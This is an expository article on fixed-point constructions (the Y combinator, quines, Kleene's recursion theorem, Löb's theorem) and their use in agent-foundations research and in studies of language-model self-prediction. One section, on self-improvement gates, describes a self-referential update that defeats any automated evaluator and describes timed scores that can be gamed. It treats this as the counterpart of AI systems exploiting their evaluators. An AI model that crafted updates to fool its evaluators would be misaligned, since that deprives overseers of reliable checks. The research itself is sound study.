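# The Y combinator and self-reference in accounts of agents that model themselves

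## Self-application, fixed points and the Y combinator

The Y combinator is an expression in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which everything is a function. Applied to any function, it returns a fixed point of that function, an input that the function leaves unchanged. It is one of several constructions from twentieth-century logic and computer science that let a finite program or sentence refer to itself. Others include quines (programs that print their own source code), Kleene's recursion theorem and the diagonal lemma. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies reasoning and choice mathematically, use these constructions to explain how an agent could reason about itself.

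### An agent inside its own model

The difficulty arises because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces it through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, and because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. A complete model of her world contains Emmy, including the model in her head, which contains another Emmy with another model, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a problem of size, since the self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room for anything else.

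The size problem may not matter in practice if no real agent models anything completely and people get by with crude pictures of themselves. But a crude model does not solve a second problem in the same survey, which concerns a map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so no map of the final route can be accurate. Leaving out detail does not help, because if the map shows only whether the road turns left or right, the builders will turn the other way.

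The example still works when the prediction is a single yes or no. Suppose an agent predicts whether it will press a button, then applies a rule to that prediction to decide what to do. Under the rule "do what I do", it presses exactly when it has predicted pressing, so either prediction comes true, whereas under "do the opposite of what I do", it presses exactly when it has predicted not pressing, so neither does. The agent cannot settle either case by simulating itself, because the simulated agent would have to run a simulation too. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about two agents that each run the other to see what it does, which results in an infinite loop.

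### Fixed points and the diagonal pattern

In both cases, an accurate prediction x is a fixed point of the rule f that leads from prediction to action, meaning that f(x) = x. The copying rule is the identity function, so both possible predictions are fixed points. The contrary rule is negation, which has no fixed points. In arithmetic, squaring has the fixed points 0 and 1, and adding 1 has none.

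In November 2018, Scott Garrabrant published an online sequence of exercises and essays on fixed points. Garrabrant had been giving two answers to people who asked what mathematics to learn before starting on agent foundations. One was to take the introductory class in every subfield, since later classes had proved much less useful. The other was to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. The exercises, which Sam Eisenstat helped to develop, need little more than first courses in logic, set theory, topology and computability. Garrabrant offers them as preparation and says they have no direct connection with AI safety.

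The sequence sorts the theorems into three families. Topological theorems show that a fixed point exists but not where it is, and if there are several, they give no basis for choosing one. For example, if a continuous function f on the numbers from 0 to 1 has f(0) greater than 0 and f(1) less than 1, then f(x) starts above x and ends below it, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. Iterative theorems also give a procedure for finding the fixed point. For example, applying f(x) = −x/2 repeatedly, from any starting number, produces values that approach 0, the only fixed point.

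Diagonal theorems need neither continuity nor convergence. They feed a function, or the code for it, to itself. Given f, define a second function g, and then apply g to g:

```
g(x) := f(x(x))
g(g)  = f(g(g))
```

Replacing x with g in the first line gives the second, which shows that g(g) is a fixed point of f. This holds for any f, provided that x(x) makes sense in the setting, so that the same thing can serve as a function and as the input to a function.

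Garrabrant finds this pattern in every theorem of the diagonal family and lists its uses in MIRI's research. The use that matters for Emmy is that the pattern, through quines, gives a basic foundation for why an agent reasoning about itself might make sense at all. How much self-reasoning this foundation supports depends on the setting, and the lambda calculus is the most minimal setting available.

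### Enough lambda calculus to follow a derivation

The notation λx.M stands for the function that takes an input x and returns M, and M N applies the function M to the input N. The only rule of computation is β-reduction, which evaluates (λx.M) N by replacing x with N wherever x stands in M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of λx.(x² − 2x + 5) applied to 2, which reduces to 4 − 4 + 5, or 5. Each function takes one input, so a function of two inputs takes the first and returns a function that takes the second. M N P therefore means (M N) P. Functions can also encode numbers, arithmetic and the truth values. "True" is λx.λy.x, which returns the first of two inputs, and "false" is λx.λy.y, which returns the second. The numerals and the "if" in the derivations below are shorthand for such encodings.

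The lambda calculus allows a function to be applied to itself, written x x. In set theory, a function is a set of input–output pairs, and a function that took itself as input would violate the axiom that keeps sets from containing themselves. The lambda calculus instead treats a function as a rule, which can be applied to itself without contradiction. Self-application may not produce a result, however. The term (λx.x x)(λx.x x), which logicians write as Ω, β-reduces to itself, so its reduction never ends.

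### Deriving Y

What the lambda calculus lacks is global names, and a recursive definition seems to need one. The factorial function ought to satisfy this equation:

```
fact = λn. if n = 0 then 1 else n × fact (n − 1)
```

As a definition it fails, because "fact" occurs on the right and nothing has yet given it a meaning. Cecchetti (2025), in *Recursive Functions*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, gets from here to Y in a few moves. First, turn the troublesome name into an input:

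```
F := λf.λn. if n = 0 then 1 else n × f (n − 1)
```

F is an ordinary term. It returns the factorial function when applied to the factorial function, so the factorial function is a fixed point of F.

We have no factorial function to hand it, but we do have F, which is nearly one. Applying F to F fails for a simple reason: the body of F applies f to a number, whereas F expects a function before it will accept a number. The repair is to write f f wherever the body had f, so that the input first receives a copy of itself. The repaired term is λf.F (f f), and applying it to itself gives the factorial function. This is Garrabrant's g(g) in another notation. Since the repair relied on nothing peculiar to factorials, we can make F an input as well:

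```
Y := λf.(λx.f (x x)) (λx.f (x x))
```

To check that Y F is a fixed point of F, reduce it twice:

```
Y F  →  (λx.F (x x)) (λx.F (x x))
     →  F ((λx.F (x x)) (λx.F (x x)))
```

Y F reduces to the first line, which appears in full inside the outer brackets on the second line. So Y F = F (Y F). The two are equal because they reduce to a common term, although Y F does not itself reduce to F (Y F). Alan Turing found a slightly longer combinator, Θ, for which Θ F does reduce to F (Θ F).

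OpenDSA's *Recursive Functions*, a chapter in an online programming textbook, applies the construction to the factorial of 3. Each step below replaces Y F with F (Y F) and works out the "if":

```
Y F 3  =  F (Y F) 3
       =  3 × (Y F 2)
       =  3 × (2 × (Y F 1))
       =  3 × (2 × (1 × (Y F 0)))
       =  3 × (2 × (1 × 1))
       =  6
```

At 0, the "if" returns 1 and discards the branch that contains another Y F. The calculation therefore makes only four copies of F, not the endless series that threatened Emmy, though the finite term Y F can produce as many more as a larger number requires.

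### When the copies never stop

That calculation assumed that the computer evaluates Y F only when it is needed. Many languages, including Python, evaluate a function's input before running the function. In these languages, F never runs in the second line of the check above. Its input unfolds into F applied to another term, which unfolds in the same way, so the computer keeps building F (F (F (…))) and never uses the number 3.

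The remedy is to wrap the self-application in a function that waits. In place of x x, write λz.x x z, which behaves in the same way once it receives an input z but counts as a finished value until then. The result is the Z combinator:

```
Z := λf.(λx.f (λz.x x z)) (λx.f (λz.x x z))
```

Factorial works again with Z because the input to F is already a value, so F runs, and the next copy unfolds only when F calls it on a smaller number.

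Neither test case produces an answer under any order of evaluation. The identity function λx.x represents "do what I do". Cecchetti shows that Y applied to it gives Ω, the term that reduces to itself forever, even though every term is a fixed point of the identity, including harmless ones such as "true". Using Z instead only postpones the loop, because it yields a function that loops on the first input it receives.

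For "do the opposite of what I do", let N be Y applied to negation. Then N = not N, and reduction produces not (not (not (…))) without end. This failure is unavoidable, because if N came out as "true", then "true" would equal "not true", which is "false", and all terms in the calculus would be equal. A theorem that Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 rules this out. It shows that when a term reduces in two different ways, the two results can always be reduced further to a common term, so "true" and "false" never become equal. From outside, the copying and contrary agents look the same because neither ever acts, although the copying rule has valid answers that Y doesn't produce and the contrary rule has none.

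### Curry's paradox

This is tolerable in programming, because a program that runs forever returns nothing and leaves other programs unaffected. But Church and Curry wanted their systems to serve as foundations for logic. Church published the lambda calculus in 1932 as part of a proposed foundation for logic and mathematics, and Curry was developing combinatory logic, a close relative without variables, for a similar purpose. In both systems, terms could stand for propositions as well as for functions and numbers. In 1935 Rosser and Stephen Kleene, both former graduate students of Church, proved the two systems inconsistent. Rosser (1984) recounts this under the heading "A Debacle" in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*.

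The proof by Kleene and Rosser was intricate. Curry found a much shorter one in 1942, and it needs only implication. In English it runs on a sentence such as "If this sentence is true, then all numbers are prime." Rosser's version uses the fixed point directly. Pick any proposition A, however absurd, and apply Y to the function λx.(x implies A). The result is a term Φ with Φ = (Φ implies A). Then:

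1. Φ implies Φ, as every proposition implies itself.
2. Φ implies (Φ implies A), putting the equal term for the second Φ.
3. Φ implies A, because assuming Φ twice is no different from assuming it once.
4. Φ, because line 3 is equal to Φ.
5. A, from lines 3 and 4.

Since A was arbitrary, the system proves every sentence. The argument does not use negation, so changing the rules for negation does not block it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) explains, one must either prevent such sentences from arising or give up one of the rules of inference.

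Like N, Φ reduces without end, unfolding into ((… implies A) implies A). In a programming language, that is all that happens. In the logic, a paradox arises because the rules apply to Φ even though its reduction never finishes. "Every proposition implies itself", for example, applies whether or not Φ ever reduces to a truth value. Curry reached a similar conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox*, he held that the paradoxical term has a meaning but does not denote a proposition, so the laws of logic do not apply to it. He also thought it an advantage that the system could express such terms, because one could then analyse the paradox within the system.

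Attempts to build a logic on that basis went slowly. Frederic Fitch weakened the calculus until the fixed-point theorem failed, while Wilhelm Ackermann kept the full calculus and weakened implication. Rosser judged both systems far too weak to found mathematics on, and thought that Curry's own repair, which combined a theory of types with a weaker implication, was unlikely to be adopted. In 1936 Church salvaged the calculus of functions without the logic. The consistent core of Curry's combinatory logic also survived, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)* notes that it became a kind of prototype for functional programming languages.

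### Calling oneself and reading oneself

An agent might use self-reference to run itself or to prove things about itself, and Y supports only the first use. In Y F, F receives the finished function as its input f. F can call f on arguments and use the results, but it cannot inspect f's definition.

No term in the lambda calculus can read the text of the term it is applied to, because it would have to distinguish equal terms, and equal terms are interchangeable everywhere in the calculus. Suppose some term L returned the number of symbols in its argument. Since (λx.x) 3 reduces to 3, the two terms are equal, and L must give equal results for both. But their lengths differ, so two different numbers would have to be equal, which the Church–Rosser theorem rules out.

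Unlike factorial, Demski and Garrabrant's agents need to read their own source code, because they decide what to do by searching for proofs about what that code will output. Calling itself would not help such an agent, because each call would start the same search from the beginning. Demski and Garrabrant instead use quining to give the agent its source code as a finite piece of text.

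## Programs that contain their own source code: quines and Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine prints its own source code without reading it from anywhere outside itself. Here is one in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text between the quotation marks is data. It serves as a template, which the program stores under the name s. The instruction print(s%s) then fills in the template and prints the result. In Python, a % between a text and a value inserts the value into the text. The value goes wherever the text has %r, with quotation marks around it, and %% turns into a single %. Since the value here is s, the template goes into its own gap:

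```
template:   s=%r;print(s%%s)
filled in:  s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The filled-in template matches the program character for character.

The program has 31 characters and the template only 16. The template spells out the rest of the program and has a two-character gap where its own text belongs. The program uses the template twice, as the form to fill in and as the text that fills it, so the template doesn't have to contain a copy of the whole program, as Emmy's model of the world had to contain a model of Emmy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that no finite text can contain a full literal copy of itself as a part, because a part is shorter than the whole. A quine can still print its full text because it contains what it needs to rebuild that text.

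John von Neumann arrived at the same design for physical machines in the late 1940s. He wanted to know how a machine could build another as complex as itself, as living things do, when manufactured machines usually make things simpler than themselves. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts that it could pick up and join. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller. The tape describes these three modules but not itself. The controller directs the copier to duplicate the tape and the constructor to build new modules from one copy, then attaches the other copy to them. Like the template, the tape is used once as instructions and once as material to copy.

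### Computing with one's own source code

A program that has rebuilt its own text can do more than print it. To apply some other function, change the instruction and make the same change in the template. This program prints its own length, which is 41:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

No term in the lambda calculus can measure the text of its argument, so this is already more than the Y combinator offers. The method also works for functions that take a further input. Open Logic Project's *The Fixed-Point Theorem*, a textbook chapter, uses an operation diag that replaces each x in a text with a quoted copy of that text. For any function g, the following program then runs g on the program's own source code and an input y:

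```
g(diag('g(diag(x), y)'), y)
```

A programmer can therefore write "my own source code" anywhere in a program, as if the text were already in memory. In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) asks readers to write a program that reads a file and prints "That's me!" if the file matches the program's own source code. Fenner explains that such a program starts by rebuilding its own text.

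### Kleene's recursion theorem

φ_x denotes the function that the program with source code x computes, which may have no value on some inputs because the program may run forever. The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938, concerns transformations of programs. If f is a total computable function from source code to source code, meaning a procedure that rewrites programs and always finishes, then some program e satisfies φ_e = φ_f(e), so e behaves exactly like its rewritten version. Fenner credits this form to Hartley Rogers and uses Kleene's name for the form in the previous subsection, in which a program carries out any task on its own source code. Each form follows from the other in a few lines.

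The proof that Zhang and colleagues give has three steps:

1. Let d(x) be the source code of a program that first runs program x on x's own source code. If that run finishes, its output is another program, which d(x) then runs on the input. Producing d(x) means writing this program down, not running it, so d always finishes.
2. Let v be the source code of a program that computes f(d(x)) from x.
3. Let e = d(v).

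Then:

```
φ_e  =  φ_d(v)         since e = d(v)
     =  φ_(φ_v(v))     by the definition of d
     =  φ_f(d(v))      since program v computes f(d(x)) from x
     =  φ_f(e)         since e = d(v)
```

The second line applies v to its own source code. The function d has the same role as the wrapper in the Z combinator, since it postpones this self-application until someone runs the program.

The source code that f receives can be inspected, unlike the function that Y supplies, so f can treat two programs differently even if they always behave the same way.

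The theorem also differs from a quine in that e and f(e) behave the same but may have different text. For example, if f adds a comment to the end of every program, each program behaves the same as its rewritten version, but their text always differs. If f(x) is instead a program that prints x, then e behaves like a program that prints e, so e prints its own source code and is a quine.

Let f(x) be a program that runs x and gives the opposite answer. By the theorem, some program e behaves the same as f(e). This is possible because neither ever returns an answer. Negation has no fixed point among the answers yes and no, but it has one if running forever counts as a third outcome.

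### What an agent can learn by simulating itself

An agent that has its own source code can search it for a particular instruction, compare it with another agent's code, or run it. Fenner's exercises include the two test cases as machines that run their own code. One runs itself on the input it has received, and the other runs itself and reverses the result.

Neither machine halts. If a run took n steps, the simulation inside it would have to go through the same n steps, and the machine would also spend steps rebuilding its source code, so the run would take more than n steps, a contradiction. This argument applies to both copying and reversing. As with the Y combinator, the copying agent never halts even though either answer would have been correct.

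Self-simulation can succeed when the simulated copy faces an easier problem. Fenner's factorial machine, for example, computes the factorial of n by running itself on n − 1, and the chain ends at 0. An agent could similarly work out what it would do in a simpler situation. This fails only when the agent simulates itself in the situation it is deciding about.

A time limit guarantees that the simulation stops. Kleene's theorem provides a program that simulates its own first T steps, which Zhang and colleagues report that Cutland, who wrote a textbook on computability, named "introspection". But the simulated copy begins as the original did, by rebuilding its source code and starting a T-step simulation. That simulation takes at least T steps, so the time runs out before the copy reaches its decision. If both test agents have a fallback action for this case, both will act, but the fallback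 alone determines what they do, and the simulation gives them no information.

Fenner reads too much into the recursion theorem in taking it to refute an early criticism of AI, that machines cannot be self-aware. The program that prints "That's me!" compares two texts, and it would make the same comparison if the stored text were another program's source code. The stored text is the program's own because the programmer built it that way, and no step in the program checks this.

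Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that one internal state of a language model can vary with another without being about it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity in the network passes a threshold could be reliable without any self-monitoring. They contrast this with reflective programs, which can obtain descriptions of the values they are using and act on them. Programs built by Kleene's method come close to this standard, but they obtain their source code rather than their current memory. Accurate source code is enough for Demski and Garrabrant's agents, because the designer has already tied the code's output to the agent's action.

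### An update that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Self-simulation never finishes, and a predictor that must always finish will sometimes be wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind about AI systems that modify themselves. In its model, an automated gate V examines the current agent p and a proposed update q, and must always halt with a decision to accept or reject the update. Theorem 1 shows that no gate can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement), even for a very simple score that is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

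For the proof, suppose that V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Then consider this update:

```
q, on input 0:   run V(p, q)
                 if V accepts, output 0
                 if V rejects, output 1
```

The program q refers to its own source code, and the recursion theorem shows that such a program exists. Let f(e) be the program that runs V(p, e) and responds as above, and let q be a program that behaves like f(q). If V accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete. Unlike the agents that simulate themselves, q always halts, because V does.

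Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 nearly restates Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property. Moser and colleagues add the specific update that defeats a given gate, and they regard this update as the formal counterpart of AI systems that learn to exploit their evaluators. They then extend the construction to a search procedure that has to find only one improvement in a list of proposals. This search also fails, even if it can read the code that generates the list, because the first proposal can be a program that checks whether the search has picked it.

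These are worst-case results, and they don't show how often a real update would behave like q. They also rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that requires a proof of improvement, which is more useful but will miss infinitely many improvements.

Bounded evaluation restores both guarantees, but for a less ambitious score. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate has a finite list of proposals, each of which it can generate within a time limit. The gate can then simulate every proposal for T steps and return one that beats p, if there is one. Running the gate takes more than T steps, so the program q cannot run it and still answer in time. q therefore scores 0 and no longer defeats the gate. Moser and colleagues give machine-checked proofs of this result and of the two impossibility theorems.

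However, the restored guarantees cover only the timed score, which can rise while real performance falls. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but always just after the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. If each update brings one task within the time limit and breaks another, the gate accepts every update, and after five of them both scores are 5. None of these updates refers to itself or to the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

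### The "introspection threshold"

Zhang and colleagues use self-simulation to construct successor programs. They combine a T-step self-simulator with an evaluator, which assesses the record of the simulation, and a modifier, which uses the assessment to rewrite the source code. If all three always finish, Kleene's theorem yields a program that carries out these steps on its own source code and outputs a successor, which can do the same.

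The paper connects this program with von Neumann's idea of a critical size. He thought machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI has a similar "introspection threshold", meaning that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the architecture just described.

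One of their theorems shows that a self-modifying program can reach any source code through a finite series of modifications, including changes to the part that does the modifying. But the proof enumerates every possible text and uses an evaluator that accepts all of them, so it doesn't show whether the modifications are improvements. A second theorem shows that a finite system that can compute any edit to itself, without receiving its own code from outside, must be able to reproduce its entire source code. This follows almost directly from the definition, because leaving the code unchanged counts as an edit. A third theorem uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

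All of this applies to language models only by analogy. The condition that a system receives no code from outside also rules out the easiest way for a software agent to access its own code, which is to read its own files. Zhang and colleagues place an agent that does this below the threshold because it depends on its environment. They accept that their verdict on current models is an assessment of architecture and does not follow from Kleene's theorem. They base it on three features: the models cannot read their own weights, a single pass through the network allows only limited computation, and what the models say about themselves may echo their training text. They call the result "quasi-introspection", in which models have partial knowledge of their abilities and a weak capacity to predict their own behaviour.

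### How well language models predict themselves

Much of the evidence concerns privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same data would lack. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found conflicting results. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did this better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged sentences.

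A large experiment from September 2026 found little sign of privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured twelve model versions from six laboratories on nine behavioural tests. One test recorded, for each exam subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers then correlated various predictions of these rates with the measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

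| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

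Asking a model about itself was thus no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not do detectably better than smaller models, although the data could not rule out a small gain.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to make a narrower prediction, whether an edit to a prompt would change a response. In one example, a model misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed the function's two parameters. The training carried over to new prompts. To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself.

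*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped observers predict it better than explanations by other models did, even when those other models were stronger. The advantage appeared in every model family tested. These findings are compatible with the contrary evidence, because explaining a particular response is a different task from estimating one's habits across many situations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The survey's rating of self-prediction as weak is therefore reasonable, but its claim elsewhere that the results of Song and colleagues imply no privileged access at all is too strong. None of these experiments tests the threshold itself, since none examines whether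 better self-prediction leads to sustained self-improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models by finetuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A quine avoids it because its template already includes the instructions that use the template, whereas a record of past behaviour leaves out the effects of training on that record. Kleene's theorem applies in principle, because measuring a program under a time limit and then training it on the results is a computable transformation, so some program behaves the same before and after. But that program may have nothing to train, and the theorem gives no reason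 to expect repeated rounds of finetuning to produce a useful one.

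## Agents that prove things about themselves: the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem

An agent that searches for proofs about its own source code needs a formal language that can describe programs, sentences and proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the language of arithmetic is enough. He gave every sentence and every proof its own number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of binary digits. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation that the language of arithmetic can express.

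The usual system for such proofs is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and induction. Below, ⌜A⌝ is the code of the sentence A, and □A is the arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a proof of A.

### A sentence that calculates its own code

The diagonal lemma concerns any formula F(x) that states a property of a number x. It provides a sentence ψ for which PA proves that ψ holds if and only if F(⌜ψ⌝) does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a slightly more general version. Without the extra generality, the construction has three steps:

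1. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence that results from putting the formula's own code in place of x.
2. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)).
3. Let ψ be the sentence β(⌜β⌝).

Then:

```
ψ  =  β(⌜β⌝)        by the definition of ψ
   =  F(e(⌜β⌝))     by the definition of β
   ↔  F(⌜ψ⌝)        since PA can calculate that e(⌜β⌝) = ⌜ψ⌝
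```

This is a quine in arithmetic. The formula β is the template, ⌜β⌝ is the quoted copy of it, and e puts the copy into the gap. The sentence ψ contains instructions for calculating its own code, not the code itself.

ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) are different texts, because one contains a calculation and the other its result. The recursion theorem also allowed two texts to differ, provided that the programs behaved the same. Sentences have no behaviour, and the lemma instead guarantees a proof in PA that both are true or both are false. That is a loose connection. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there are infinitely many primes, so these two sentences are provably equivalent as well. Its value to an agent is that the agent can use the equivalence as a step in its own proofs.

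### "I am not provable" and "I am provable"

The opposite case is Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to "G is not provable". If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, since any proof that exists can be checked in PA. But G is equivalent to the negation of □G, so PA would contradict itself. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

The sentence "I am not true" would be contradictory, because it would be true exactly if it were not true. The diagonal lemma would produce this sentence if arithmetic could express truth, so Alfred Tarski concluded that it cannot. Gödel's sentence does not lead to the same contradiction, because a sentence can be true without having a proof.

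An agent can follow the contrary rule in the same way. Suppose it searches all proofs up to some length and presses a button only if it finds a proof that it will not. If it found one, it would press the button, and PA could prove this by tracing the program's run, which again would make PA inconsistent. So the search fails and the agent does not press. Writing out the entire failed search gives a proof that the agent will not press, but that proof is too long for the agent to find. Unlike the agent that simulates itself, this one always reaches a decision, though it cannot predict that decision beforehand.

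The copying test case becomes a sentence H that is equivalent to "H is provable". Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves it. Either answer looks consistent, since H is true if it is provable and false if it is not. Bailitis recounts two replies in a talk on Löb's theorem, which settled the question. Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that it depends on how one expresses provability in arithmetic. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that H is provable if the formula that expresses provability meets stronger requirements.

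### Löb's theorem

Löb proved, more generally, that if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P. Henkin's sentence is a special case, because the equivalence that defines H includes "if H is provable, then H".

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for any sentences A and B:

- **Fact 1:** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **Fact 2:** PA proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
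- **Fact 3:** PA proves □A → □□A, which is Fact 1 stated inside the system.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". PA can then prove each of these lines:

```
 1.  □P → P                  assumption
 2.  ψ ↔ (□ψ → P)            diagonal lemma
 3.  □(ψ → (□ψ → P))         line 2, Fact 1
 4.  □ψ → □(□ψ → P)          line 3, Fact 2
 5.  □ψ → (□□ψ → □P)         line 4, Fact 2
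 6.  □ψ → □□ψ                Fact 3
 7.  □ψ → □P                 lines 5 and 6
 8.  □ψ → P                  lines 7 and 1
 9.  ψ                       lines 8 and 2
10.  □ψ                      line 9, Fact 1
11.  P                       lines 8 and 10
```

*Exercises for Mathematical Logic* (2026), a set of university problems, suggests a shorter proof of Löb's theorem. It uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA proves □P → P, then adding "not P" to its axioms gives a system that proves P is not provable in PA. This amounts to the enlarged system proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves P.

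Replacing "provable" with "true" in ψ gives the sentence in Curry's paradox. Graham Priest, in an essay for *Inference* (2021), finds the same structure in both arguments. They differ in line 1. "If P is true, then P" seems to hold for every P, so Curry's argument proves everything, but PA can prove "If P is provable, then P" only when it also proves P.

### The same proof as a program

*Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) considers typed languages in which every program finishes. In such a language, one can read a type as a proposition and a program of that type as its proof. □X is the type of source code for programs of type X, and □X → X is the type of an interpreter, which takes source code and runs it. If the language had an interpreter for every type, Löb's theorem would yield a program of the empty type, a proof of a falsehood. A language that satisfies the theorem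 therefore cannot interpret itself. The paper also describes the sentence ψ as a Python quine. With □, the quine only mentions its own code, so it finishes. Replacing □ with an evaluator gives Curry's version, which has to run that code and loops forever.

Löb's theorem connects the constructions in the earlier sections. In *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator* (2016), Neel Krishnaswami writes the theorem's proof as a program and notes that erasing the steps that quote and unquote code leaves exactly Curry's Y. In *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017), Alex Kavvos finds that Löb's theorem is the type of Kleene's recursion theorem, which takes a function that turns the source code of an A into an A and gives a program that applies this function to its own source code.

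### Why two FairBots cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Critch uses these payoffs, with Player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It gets its own source code by quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate and no opponent can exploit them, but adding a comment to one of them makes both defect.

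*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, the first cooperates only if it proves that the second will, which depends on what the second proves about the first, and so on. Both searches therefore seem bound to fail, which would make both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

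In fact, the two FairBots cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". From the source code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would give proofs of both, so PA also proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B both hold. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B, and both searches succeed. The regress argument fails because a proof need not follow each program's search into the other's. This proof uses only what each program would do if its search succeeded. In *Open technical problem*, Critch describes Löb's theorem as a way for agents to avoid simulating each other endlessly. Since the proof concerns the programs' behaviour, the FairBots can be written in different programming languages.

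Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, depending on which outcome the programs try to prove. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a mirror image of FairBot that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. They show that swapping the two actions throughout both programs also swaps them in the outcome. Two of these programs therefore defect against each other, although they sound more generous than FairBot.

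FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot. PrudentBot has to look for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. PA cannot prove that any such search fails, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a search fails would prove PA consistent.

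### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues let FairBot search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch's version, FairBot_k, stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. Analyzing it requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if the system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k characters, then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

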